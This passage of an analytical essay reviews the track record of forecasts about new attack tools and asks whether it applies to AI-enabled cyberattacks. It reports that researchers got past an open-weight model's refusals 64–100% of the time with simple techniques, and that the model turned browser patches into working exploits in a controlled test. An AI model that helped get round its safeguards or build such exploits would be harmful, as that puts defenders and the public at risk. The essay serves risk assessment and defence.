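Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, tried to calculate the interval between a flaw's patch and its exploitation from open records. Of 3,758 flaws with evidence of exploitation, only 590 had dates for both. They excluded 135 whose exploitation date was only the day a catalogue added many flaws at once, and 89 whose two dates they couldn't put in order. The patch came first for 307 of the remaining 366, by a median of 188 days. For the other 59, the evidence of exploitation came first, by a median of 7.6 days. Even after the exclusions, most exploitation dates were only the day a catalogue listed the flaw, so the 188-day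 median is weak evidence of how fast attackers work. They recommend reporting the two groups separately because a single average "mixes two populations".

### Did AI cause the fall?

AI can't have caused most of the decline. The average fell by 70 days between 2018 and 2025, and 58 days of that drop had happened by 2023, which was ChatGPT's first full year and two years before the first known intrusions run largely by AI.

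Zero-day attacks also increased before capable AI agents existed. Mandiant counted 80 exploited zero-days in 2021, up from the previous record of 32 in 2019. It suggested that the causes included more software online and a growing trade in exploits. The number fell to 55 in 2022 and later rose again.

The average was already falling before 2023, so a further fall after that is weak evidence about AI. The fall would have to be faster than the earlier trend to suggest that AI was responsible, and up to 2025 it wasn't. The average dropped by 27 days between 2021–22 and 2023, then by 12 days over the next two years. Mandiant didn't consider 2025 a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI.

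The figures for 2026 may be different. Attackers exploited 141 newly disclosed flaws from January to August, compared with 127 in all of 2025, according to a news report on Google's findings (Greig, 2026). At that pace, the 2026 total would be about two-thirds higher than the 2025 total. Google's analysts attributed the increase to rapid attacks on known flaws rather than a surge in new zero-days, and thought attackers might be using language models to turn patches into exploits. But the number of flaws disclosed each month also doubled, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, so attackers had many more to choose from.

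Some recent figures are also similar to older ones. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports Rapid7's finding for the third quarter of 2026. In Metrick and colleagues' sample from 2018 and 2019, attackers had exploited about 70% of the flaws within a week of the patch. Because one figure counts from disclosure and the other from the patch, and they come from different companies, the comparison can't rule out a change, but it doesn't show a sharp acceleration either.

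AI could even speed up attackers without lowering the average time-to-exploit. In the earlier example, 70 zero-days and 30 n-days gave an average of −2 days. Suppose AI lets attackers exploit twice as many n-days in half the time, so there are 60 at 20 days each. The average rises slightly, to about −1.5 days, even though defenders are worse off.

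## Why did so many forecasts miss, and why did some come true?

Of the 49 decided forecasts, 21 were misses and 24 were only partial hits. Five explanations are plausible: the tools sped up the wrong step, attackers already had cheaper methods, defenders responded, the warnings prevented the harm, or the forecasters had reasons to exaggerate or to reassure. Several can apply to the same case, and any of them is easy to fit to a failed forecast afterwards. A good explanation should also fit the tools that attackers did adopt.

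### The tool sped up the wrong step

An attack takes several steps, such as finding a target, getting in, moving through the network and making money from the result. A tool that speeds up one step helps only to the extent that this step was holding the attacker back. Amdahl's law, named after the computer scientist Gene Amdahl, gives the total speed-up:

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

where f is the share of the work that the tool affects and s is how many times faster it makes that share.

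Suppose an intrusion takes 100 hours. If a tool does 30 of those hours' work ten times faster, that part takes 3 hours and the whole intrusion takes 73, so it is about 1.4 times faster. If the tool covers 90 of the hours, the total falls to 19, which is about 5.3 times faster.

| Share of the work affected (illustrative) | Total speed-up if the tool is 10 times faster | Total speed-up if the tool is instant |
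|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |

In the first row, even a perfect tool would hardly improve on the ordinary one. In the second, the 10 hours the tool doesn't affect become more than half of the remaining work, so they are the new bottleneck.

This explanation fits the election deepfakes, because forgers could already make up a false story easily and the hard part was getting people to see and believe it. It also fits patch-based exploit generation, which automated only the quickest of Errata Security's five steps. By contrast, once an abuser has a photo, making the fake is nearly all of the remaining work, and nudification apps do it in moments.

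In some cases, people said early on that a step was unimportant, so that judgement doesn't rest only on hindsight. Errata objected in 2008, the same year as the research it criticised. In 2021, CSET recommended focusing on how propaganda spreads, three years before OpenAI described campaigns that struggled to spread theirs.

The formula understates how much a tool can help a beginner. Someone who can't write an exploit won't get past that step however long they spend on it, but a tool that supplies the exploit removes the barrier, as exploit kits did for their customers. The formula also assumes that the attacker keeps doing the same work, but cheaper attacks can make new targets worthwhile, as EFF argued about thermostats.

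Before making a prediction, forecasters could look for the stages of an attack that are hardest for attackers. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed a method for this in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025). They studied more than 12,000 cases in which people had tried to use AI in attacks and chose seven typical kinds of attack, including phishing and zero-day attacks. They then used Mandiant's incident records and experts' cost estimates to identify the hardest stages.

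Rodriguez and colleagues tested a Google model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, on 50 challenges related to those stages, and it solved 11. Its success rate was 40% on tasks such as avoiding detection but only about 6% on exploiting vulnerabilities. They concluded that AI at the time mainly added speed and scale. Later models are much better at writing exploits, so the result is out of date, but the method is still useful. Rodriguez and colleagues also proposed tracking the cost of a regularly updated "basket" of typical attacks, much as a price index tracks the cost of shopping. A forecaster could then predict which cost would fall, by how much and by when.

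### Old methods still worked

Even a tool that speeds up the right step may not interest an attacker whose current method still makes money. In *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) studied this behaviour in mass attackers, who target many computers rather than chosen victims. In their model, a new exploit has a high initial cost and an old one costs very little to keep working, so the attacker doesn't write a new one until the old one no longer earns enough.

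The old exploit loses value as owners patch their machines. If it could reach M machines at the start, the number it can still reach after time t is

M × e^(−λt)

where λ is the rate at which owners patch. Suppose that owners patch half of the remaining machines each year. An exploit that could reach a million machines at first can still reach 250,000 after two years, which may be plenty.

The model predicts that attackers will add a new exploit sooner if it is easy to write or gives them access to many machines that the old one can't. A second flaw in the same version of the same program gives access to hardly any new machines, so mass attackers should mostly ignore it.

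Allodi and colleagues tested these predictions on Symantec's records of attacks on more than a million computers, which covered up to three years for each computer. In pairs of successive attacks on similar machines, the second attack usually targeted the same flaw as the first. A new flaw became the more likely target only when the attacks were about 800 days apart, and at 1,000 days about 20% of attacks still used the same exploit.

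The clearest exception was a pair of flaws in one version of Internet Explorer, both of which attackers exploited. But the second exploit was essentially a rearranged copy of the first, so it took almost no work to write, and the model allows for such cases.

*The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015), an earlier analysis of Symantec's data, similarly found that an exploit lasted about two years before another replaced it. The rate at which new exploits appeared depended on how often the software was updated, not on when people learned of a flaw. This helps explain why announcing a new flaw or tool so often failed to produce the expected rush of attacks.

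The delays could have causes besides laziness. Allodi and colleagues acknowledged that too few people may be able to write exploits, or that attackers may have trouble finding suppliers. Their data came from one company and had been collected by 2013. The findings also don't cover spies and others who prepare an attack on a particular victim.

Still, the explanation fits many of the cases. Mirai spread by trying factory-set passwords, so its operators had no need for AutoSploit. Propagandists could slow down a video of Pelosi instead of making a deepfake, and fraudsters discussed ordinary ChatGPT more than WormGPT. The explanation also fits some tools that succeeded. Renting an exploit kit was much cheaper than writing exploits, and public exploit code similarly saves attackers much of the initial work. That is consistent with Kenna's analysts finding heavier attacks on flaws that had such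 code.

The model assumes that a new exploit costs the attacker something. If that cost falls to zero, the attacker has no reason to wait, and the old assumption that attackers will use every available flaw becomes reasonable again.

### Defenders responded

Schneier (2012) argues in *How Changing Technology Affects Security* that attackers usually adopt new technology first. A bank robber could start using a car as soon as he had one, while the police had to agree that they needed one, find the money and train their officers. But Schneier also gives examples of technology that helped defenders more, such as fingerprinting and police radio. A forecast that considers only the attacker's first move may be right for a while and then fail as defenders catch up.

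Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of bug-finding shows how this can happen even if both sides improve equally. The attacker gets a zero-day whenever he finds a flaw that the defender has missed, so the expected number is

A × (N − D) / N

where N is the number of flaws, A is the attacker's effort and D is the defender's. One unit of effort finds one flaw on average, and neither side can find more than N.

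If there are ten flaws and the attacker and defender put in equal effort, the attacker gets the most zero-days, 2.5, when each puts in five units. At ten units each, the attacker gets none because the defender has found every flaw.

The model makes three simplifying assumptions:

- What one side finds has no bearing on what the other finds.
- Nobody adds new flaws during the search.
- Each unit of effort is as productive as the last until no flaws remain.

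Garfinkel and Dafoe found that the pattern held under reasonable changes to these assumptions, such as assuming that the two sides tend to find the same flaws. However, they wrote that the long-run advantage depends on defenders finding flaws faster than new ones appear. It also depends on owners installing the fixes.

Defenders gain from growth on both sides only if they can cover every route of attack, and Garfinkel and Dafoe doubted that a warship could do this against missiles. Suppose a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile and each interceptor has a 50% chance of hitting. A quarter of the missiles get through, so 10 missiles produce 2.5 hits and 100 produce 25, even though the ship also fires ten times as many interceptors. Phishing may work similarly. If filters and wary readers stop a constant share of emails, ten times as many emails will produce ten times as many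 victims.

*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models a defender who must divide a fixed capacity between finding and patching vulnerabilities while new ones keep arriving. In one example, vulnerabilities arrive at a rate of 0.3 and the defender has a total capacity of 0.7. The best division is 0.2 for finding and 0.5 for patching. A defender who neglects either task can lose control at a level of attacker interest that a better division would have withstood.

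*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) models a defender who invests first and an attacker who then decides how hard to search for flaws. If the attacker would find a flaw at rate a and the defender at rate m, and their searches are independent, the attacker finds it first with probability a/(a + m). If the defender searches three times as fast, the attacker therefore has a 25% chance of finding it first. Since the attacker spends the effort whether or not he succeeds, he may decide not to try.

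Defenders' responses explain some misses but not others. Browser makers gradually removed the plug-ins that exploit kits depended on, which helps explain why no kit replaced Angler. But Farmer found widespread weaknesses twenty months after SATAN's release, and Metasploit brought no measurable improvement in repair times, so widespread repairs can't be why the forecasts about those two tools failed.

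The Blavatnik School of Government points out that societies rarely trust computers alone with people's lives. This also helps explain why forecasts of mass casualties failed even though computer security was often poor. When Britain's air traffic control system failed by accident in August 2023, airlines cancelled many flights, but every plane in the air landed safely. Healthcare is the main exception. A University of Minnesota study estimated that ransomware caused the deaths of 42 to 67 older or disabled patients on the US Medicare programme between 2016 and 2021.

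### When a warning prevents what it predicts

A warning can turn out wrong because people took precautions in response to it. Someone who knows only that no disaster happened can't tell whether the precautions prevented it or the warning was a false alarm.

The best-studied example is the millennium bug, or Y2K. Many older programs stored years as two digits, so they might read 2000 as 1900. The world spent up to $500 billion on the problem, according to *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005), and the date passed with few serious failures. Quiggin recalled in a later essay, *Y2K*, that sceptics then said they had been right all along, while supporters of the repairs took credit for preventing a disaster.

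Quiggin looked for places that had done little to prepare for Y2K. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and many small businesses made no preparations, yet few problems followed. Many organisations also began their 2000 financial year during 1999, before finishing their repairs, and had no serious trouble. He concluded that most of the money spent on preparations was wasted and that it would have been better to repair most systems only if they failed. He had been a public sceptic in 1999, so he was partly judging his own forecast.

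In *The Millennium Bug*, Anderson (1999) reported on a survey of computer systems across Cambridge University, including medical equipment and laboratories. The university had fixed or replaced some systems, but none of the bugs found by then would have seriously disrupted its work if left alone until January 2000. Anderson published this three weeks before that date, so hindsight can't have influenced him. He had been more worried in 1998, when he put the chance of serious national disruption at about 5%, and the possibility of chaos had influenced his purchase of a secluded house with a wood stove and a well.

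The comparison between countries has weaknesses. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) argued that early spenders such as the United States and Britain had helped countries that started late, and that small organisations had simpler problems. Quiggin replied that if waiting for others to solve the problem worked so well, Australia should have waited too.

Some of the Y2K danger was real. In Gulf Times, someone who had worked on the repairs described a medical program that began giving wrong results in January 2000, so women at high risk were told they needed no further tests. He believed the repairs had prevented tens of thousands of failures, though he admitted that some suppliers had sold unnecessary upgrades.

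To distinguish prevention from a false alarm, then, someone should compare similar targets with and without the precautions, and check whether the problems that people fixed would have caused serious harm. A rough version of the first test is possible for three of the security warnings:

| Warning | Where precautions were weak | What happened | Likelier explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SATAN will wreck the internet | Nearly two-thirds of the prominent sites in Farmer's 1996 survey | No known wave of break-ins with SATAN | False alarm |
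| Deepfakes will tip elections | The 2026 US midterms, when AI advertisements were common | No clear effect on results | False alarm so far |
| PHP2Shell will bring mass hacking | Millions of sites and servers still unpatched in late October 2026 | A few dozen known break-ins | Mostly the difficulty of the exploit, with some prevention |

The PHP case is the least certain, because the largest hosts had patched early and the remaining machines may have been less attractive to attackers. Even this rough comparison is impossible for Anthropic's warning about Mythos, because the company restricted the model from the start. Precautions may also have deterred some attackers, which would leave no record.

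### What forecasters had to gain

Many forecasters had something to sell. Before Y2K, Anderson had seen computer makers sponsor research claiming that the average company could not survive long without its computers. Customers who believed this would buy a second mainframe as a backup. In the early 1990s, a bomb in Bishopsgate, London, destroyed the systems of hundreds of firms, and some banks lost access to their data for days, but nobody reported that any of the firms had closed as a result.

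Quiggin noted that officials also had an incentive to recommend expensive Y2K repairs. An official who advised against them would get little credit if he was right and a lot of blame if he was wrong, while one who recommended them was safe either way, because a quiet New Year could always be credited to the work. Fear of lawsuits strengthened this incentive. He thought the companies selling repairs had amplified an existing fear of Y2K rather than created it. *An echo of Y2K* (2009) was harsher, criticizing governments for relying on anecdotes and on consultants "with an obvious axe to grind".

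Reassuring forecasts can also serve the forecaster's own interests. Farmer and Moore both predicted that their own tools would lead to better security, and neither prediction came true. Klaus dismissed SATAN in a message that also advertised his own scanner.

However, a forecaster's interests are a poor guide to whether the forecast was right. IBM and Symantec sold protection against exploit kits and were at least partly right about them. Klaus also appears to have been right that few hackers would use SATAN. Chesney and Citron were law professors with no obvious product to sell, and their election forecast has so far been wrong.

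Incentives probably affect the size and wording of forecasts more than their direction. MPack's seller, for example, claimed an infection rate at least three times what Blackhole's control panels showed, though the two kits were different. A vague warning also suits anyone who wants publicity, because it attracts attention with little risk of being proved wrong. This may be one reason so few of the forecasts included a size or a date.

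### Does the offense-defense balance ever change?

Maxwell Tabarrok argues more broadly against forecasts of upheaval, on the grounds that the offense-defense balance rarely changes, even during technological revolutions. The cost of computing has fallen about ten-million-fold since the 1970s, yet cyber attackers have neither taken over the world nor disappeared. He also notes that deaths in war as a share of the world's population varied greatly from year to year between 1400 and 2013 but showed almost no long-run trend. He tentatively suggests that the balance holds because attackers must also defend themselves, so a technology that makes attack easier threatens them as well.

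A related argument is that defenders adapt whenever protection costs less than the expected damage. For example, accurate long-range rifles made it easier to shoot a president, but defenders responded with armoured cars and bulletproof glass, and there was no lasting surge in assassinations.

The rifle example also shows why losses are a poor measure of the balance. If a government has to spend much more to keep its president alive, the balance has shifted towards the attacker even if no more presidents die. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* makes a similar objection to the figures on war deaths. Easier attack should lead to more wars, but easier defence can make wars longer and deadlier, as in the First World War. Deaths could therefore stay level even if the balance changed a lot.

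Military history also has clear counterexamples. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite the machine guns and barbed wire that made conquest much harder by 1914, a change that European governments failed to foresee. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* adds that many states have conquered or destroyed others, and that even a brief advantage can be enough to do so.

According to the same essay, the worst wars have become deadlier since 1600. This is weaker evidence about technology, because later wars also involved more of the world at once. A reader of the essay commented that the English Civil War killed an estimated 4.5% of the UK population but hardly affected the global death rate.

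Tabarrok's argument is a good reason to doubt forecasts of sudden, permanent collapse, such as Parker's, but it is much weaker against forecasts about one kind of attack or victim. Exploit kits gave criminals a cheap way into ordinary people's computers for about nine years, and their later decline did not undo the harm to victims. Lohn (2025) collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers, nine that it favours defenders, and 48 other claims about its character. He concluded that AI will strengthen some and weaken others, so there is no single answer to which side it will help.

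### What the successful forecasts had in common

All four full hits covered only about a year and predicted little change. Quittner expected SATAN to have little effect in 1995, Nisos expected few deepfakes in disinformation through the 2020 election, and the NCSC made two judgements about what AI would and would not do before 2025. Most of the obstacles to a new tool last longer than a year, so predicting little change over that period is usually safe.

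The warnings that were at least partly right generally predicted more of something that had already begun. Criminals were renting out exploit kits before IBM forecast their spread, and people were making pornographic deepfakes before Chesney and Citron published their survey. CSET, Pahlman and the NCSC expected AI to make familiar kinds of propaganda, hacking and deception cheaper or more effective. None of these forecasts depended on attackers abandoning methods that still worked.

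In the cases with the most visible harm, the tool did work that few attackers could previously do or afford, and the victims could not easily protect themselves. Exploit kits gave attackers working exploits to use against people with outdated plug-ins. Nudification apps removed the need for technical skill, and hardly anyone can keep every photo of themselves private.

Extending a trend was not enough on its own, however. Biasini expected another kit to replace Angler because Angler had replaced Blackhole, but by then browsers were becoming harder to attack and criminals could use email instead. A forecaster in 2016 needed to ask whether the conditions that had made kits profitable would last. EFF gave no date for its forecast, which proved right about nine years later even though it described tools that attackers did not yet have.

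## How far does this record apply to forecasts about AI?

A capability forecast is about what an AI system will be able to do, such as solve a given share of a set of hacking exercises. An impact forecast is about what attackers will do with the system and how much harm they will cause. Nearly all of the 68 forecasts in the tally were impact forecasts, so the share that were at least partly right, 57%, is a base rate for that kind. AI capability forecasts have a separate record, which looks quite different.

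A model can become much more capable without causing more harm. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) tries to connect the two with nine models of cyber attacks. Each model splits an attack into steps and uses experts' estimates of how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the resulting harm. A very simple version would be

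total harm = attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

If AI doubles the number of attackers and triples the attacks each one makes, harm rises sixfold. If defenders also cut each attack's chance of success by two-thirds, harm only doubles. Someone forecasting AI's impact has to get all of these numbers roughly right, while someone forecasting its capabilities only has to be right about what the model can do.

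### How capability forecasts have fared

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 experts and superforecasters, who are people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they assigned to what later happened on four AI questions:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
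|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Giving a low probability to one outcome that then happens may be bad luck, but AI did better than expected all four times. The four errors are closer to one mistake than four separate ones, because the same improvement in language models was behind all the results.

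The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt got a similar result in an earlier experiment, which ran from 2021 to 2023. AI's score on the MATH benchmark fell in "the far right tail" of what forecasters thought possible, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). By the second year, the machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' were still too low.

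The most useful test for hacking is a survey that the website AI Digest ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Its 421 respondents were mostly junior AI professionals who expected fast progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the outcomes:

| Question | Level when asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
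| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 is the level of a human expert's solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contest tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
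| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The respondents forecast AI scores well on four of the five tests of ability but badly on Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Cybench has 40 hacking tasks, which took the fastest human teams between two minutes and 25 hours. Some respondents thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because the scores would attract scrutiny. The organisers had also given respondents an outdated starting score of 35%. A US government institute had already measured 45%, as Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) acknowledged in *AI 2025 Forecasts*. The median respondent expected a rise of 27 points, which gives 62% from the organisers' starting score and 72% from the newer one. The outdated score may therefore explain about half of the error.

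The respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models. The median was 60% for cyber security, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Epoch AI counts all three as having happened, which gives a Brier score of about 0.52, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Most of that error comes from the weapons question, whose outcome is debatable because OpenAI changed its rating system partway through the year. Without that question, the score improves to 0.28. OpenAI raises a rating when a model could help someone do harm, whether or not anyone has, so the ratings measure capability.

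Forecasts for 2026 have mostly underestimated AI progress. The research organisation METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of the software tasks it can complete at a given success rate, based on how many hours they take a human expert. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey that began on 20 April, when the highest known time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. Experts predicted that it would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, superforecasters predicted 3.5 and the public predicted 3. AI had already reached three hours that month, according to Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. METR didn't publish that result, for the model Mythos, until 8 May, so many respondents probably answered without knowing it.

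Todd predicted faster AI progress than most forecasters but still underestimated it. In August 2025 he predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, but AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

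Ajeya Cotra, a forecasting researcher who came third in the AI Digest survey, also found her 2026 forecasts too slow. In January she expected models to manage 24-hour software tasks half the time by the end of the year, but by early March this already looked too low, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. She also made ten predictions about specific tasks, giving five of them about an 80% chance of happening by December and the other five about 20%. When she scored them in August in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she estimated that AI was reaching such milestones 30–50% faster than she had expected. Mathematics was furthest ahead, but no AI had come close to organising a wedding, which involves months of dealing with caterers, photographers and guests.

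Some forecasters have overestimated AI capabilities, however, though few of those with scored records have done so by much. Cotra's 2025 forecasts were somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks, according to Planned Obsolescence. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI improves extremely quickly, also predicted progress that was too fast. Two of its creators, Lifland and Kokotajlo, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that actual progress on the scenario's numerical measures was about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised the estimate to about 75%.

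### Too slow on capability, too fast on impact?

This description fits hacking fairly well, but it isn't a general rule. Forecasters underestimated results on Cybench by more than those on any other test in the survey, while Black Hat attendees expected attacks too soon and Crootof expected viral deepfakes too soon. However, AI Digest's respondents also underestimated revenue, which measures how much people use AI rather than how capable it is, by almost half. AI-planned campaigns arrived sooner than Aksela and colleagues expected. Most forecasters expected little effect on economic output and employment by now, and Todd says they were right.

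The reaction to Mythos shows both errors. In April 2026 the podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got the model, and Anthropic warned that the spread of such abilities could have severe consequences. In August the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, reports that GLM-5.3, like Mythos, could build complete exploits by itself, so the ability had spread within about five months.

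The disaster had not followed by early October, when Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos had leaked in April. PHP2Shell and a rush of other serious flaws emerged later in October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), he largely stood by his argument but admitted that he was nervous about it and that "fine" might be the wrong word.

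A weakness in his argument is that GLM-5.3 came out after defenders had spent months using Mythos to find flaws. They wouldn't have had that head start if there had been a leak in April, so the quiet weeks after August can't show what would have happened. The warnings are also hard to score, because Wiblin's depended on criminals getting the model and Anthropic said only that the consequences could be severe.

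Better impact forecasts exist, but their dates haven't arrived. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked experts in May and June 2026 how much money people would report losing to cybercrime in the FBI's annual count. The count was $10.3 billion in 2022 and nearly $21 billion in 2025. The last column extends that growth rate, as a simple baseline:

| Year | Experts, if AI progress is slow | Experts, if AI progress is rapid | If past growth continues |
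|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion | $27 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion | $43 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion | $87 billion |

By 2031, the experts' forecast of losses is below the trend, even assuming rapid AI progress. They may be right, because losses can't double every three years forever. But their forecast doesn't exaggerate the harm compared with recent history, and if the trend continues, they will also have underestimated how fast the impact would grow.

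Technology forecasts don't generally underestimate progress. Participants in the 2022 tournament were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually removed. Military forecasters have done better. *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) checked predictions from the 1990s about the year 2020 and judged their overall accuracy to be quite high.

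Mullins (2012), in *Retrospective Analysis of Technology Forecasting*, found that short-range technology forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. Yet several forecasts about AI proved wrong within a year, probably because forecasters extended an old trend after progress had sped up. Todd says he often placed his forecasts halfway between the older, slower trend and the newer, faster one, but the faster one continued.

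### Why the record may still apply

Even with better hacking software, an attacker has to choose victims, turn access into money, launder it and avoid arrest. In Lambert's example, GLM-5.3 was used to build a web page that could steal files from people who opened it in Firefox, but the attacker would still have to get people to visit the page. Exploit kit customers had the same problem and paid other criminals to send visitors to their pages.

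Most attackers also have limited aims. Lohn distinguishes states, criminals, terrorists, political activists, thrill seekers and insiders. A criminal gang wants payment, and a state may prefer to spy quietly, so neither necessarily gains from doing as much damage as possible. This helps explain why the attackers Dream described broke into 24 firewalls but made full use of only two.

Defenders can use the same models, and some can protect many others. Lohn notes that large technology companies do much of the work of preventing attacks by repairing flaws and monitoring their customers' systems.

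Another reason to keep using the record is that nearly every forecaster in the tally could have explained how the new tool differed from earlier ones. SATAN was the first scanner with such an easy interface, and deepfakes were the first convincing fake videos that amateurs could make. If a real difference were enough to set the record aside, forecasters would almost never use it.

### Why AI may be different

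Most of the older tools helped with one or two steps of an attack, and the remaining steps held attackers back. AI agents can take over many steps at once, so this bottleneck matters less. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a test in which GLM-5.3 started from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. The model worked out the flaws and built attacks on six recent versions of the browser, using about $1,000 of computing. This goes well beyond Brumley and colleagues' 2008 system, which automated only one step. However, the test was controlled and had no real victims.

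AI tools also keep improving after release. At the end of 1996, Farmer was still scanning with the version of SATAN from April 1995. Someone who runs Artex can connect it to a stronger model as soon as one comes out, so a tool that fails in its first year may succeed in its second without anyone rewriting it. An early lack of attacks is therefore less reassuring than it was for SATAN or AutoSploit.

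Restricting the best models delays attackers only briefly. In October 2026, Barry found that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested an earlier version, GLM-5.2, and put the gap at four to seven months, down from an earlier six to ten months. Of the five completed adoption lags in the tally, only Artex's was shorter than half a year. Defenders who rely on restricted access therefore have much less time than they had with most earlier tools.

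Safeguards in open models may not help much either. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's refusals 64–100% of the time, and the same techniques failed against Claude. Claude's maker, Anthropic, competes with GLM's maker, Z.ai, and has an interest in this comparison. But anyone who downloads an open model can also alter it, so its safeguards are unlikely to be as strong as those of a model its maker controls.

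### Organisations that can't keep up

The strongest argument against relying on the record is that many victims are poorly defended. Murphy and Stone, in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, call organisations with old software and too few security staff "trailing-edge". They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication (proof of identity in addition to a password), and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

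Such neglect has often been a reasonable gamble. Skilled attackers were scarce, many people with the same skills could earn a good living legally, and police caught some of those who did the most damage. Attackers had time for only a small share of vulnerable companies, so a badly defended company had a good chance of being left alone. Murphy and Stone argue that AI will remove this protection by replacing scarce human labour. They also expect most companies to continue to invest in security only after an attack has hurt them.

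Forecasts of mass attack failed partly because nobody had the time to attack everyone. If AI is removing that limit, the record is a misleading guide to forecasts about AI. For example, a company that installs updates within two weeks was fairly safe when attackers took a month to use a new flaw. If attackers take a day, the company is exposed for most of those two weeks.

Murphy and Stone's argument is persuasive about who will suffer but much less precise about how much they will suffer. It predicts a dramatic increase in attacks "in the near future", with no number or date. The prediction is therefore the same kind of warning as most of those in the tally, and can count as a partial hit at most.

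### Updating the base rate

Forecasters can use Bayes' rule to combine the old record with new evidence. One example of a claim they could assess this way is that AI will make break-ins at British businesses at least twice as common in 2027 as in 2025. This claim has a direction, a size and a date. A repeated survey of businesses could measure the increase, though separating out AI's share would take more work.

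A reasonable starting point is about 10%, the Laplace-corrected share of forecasts that were right on all three counts. None of the four full hits was a warning, but most warnings had no date and so could not have been full hits. Of the seven decided warnings that did have a date, none was a full hit, and Laplace's formula turns 0 out of 7 into 1/9, or 11%, which is close to the share for all forecasts.

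It is easiest to do the update with odds, the chance that the claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true / chance of the evidence if it is false)

1. A 10% probability is odds of 1 to 9.
2. GLM-5.3 turned Firefox repairs into working attacks. Suppose that such a result was 90% likely by now if break-ins are going to double, and 60% likely if they aren't. The ratio is only 1.5, because impressive demonstrations have often led to little harm. The odds become 1 to 6, or 14%.
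3. Reported attacks in which AI did attack work rose sixfold from 2025 to 2026. Suppose this was 60% likely if the claim is true and 20% likely if it is false. The ratio is 3, because real attacks are closer to what the claim is about. The odds become 1 to 2, or 33%.

The base rate itself is uncertain, with a 95% range of 3–19%. Both ends of that range move a long way:

| Starting probability | After the Firefox test | After the incident counts |
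|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4% | 12% |
| 10% | 14% | 33% |
| 19% | 26% | 51% |

The likelihoods are judgements, and someone else could reasonably choose different ones. The two pieces of evidence also overlap, since better models help explain both. If that overlap means the ratio for the incident counts should be only 2, the estimate falls from 33% to 25%.

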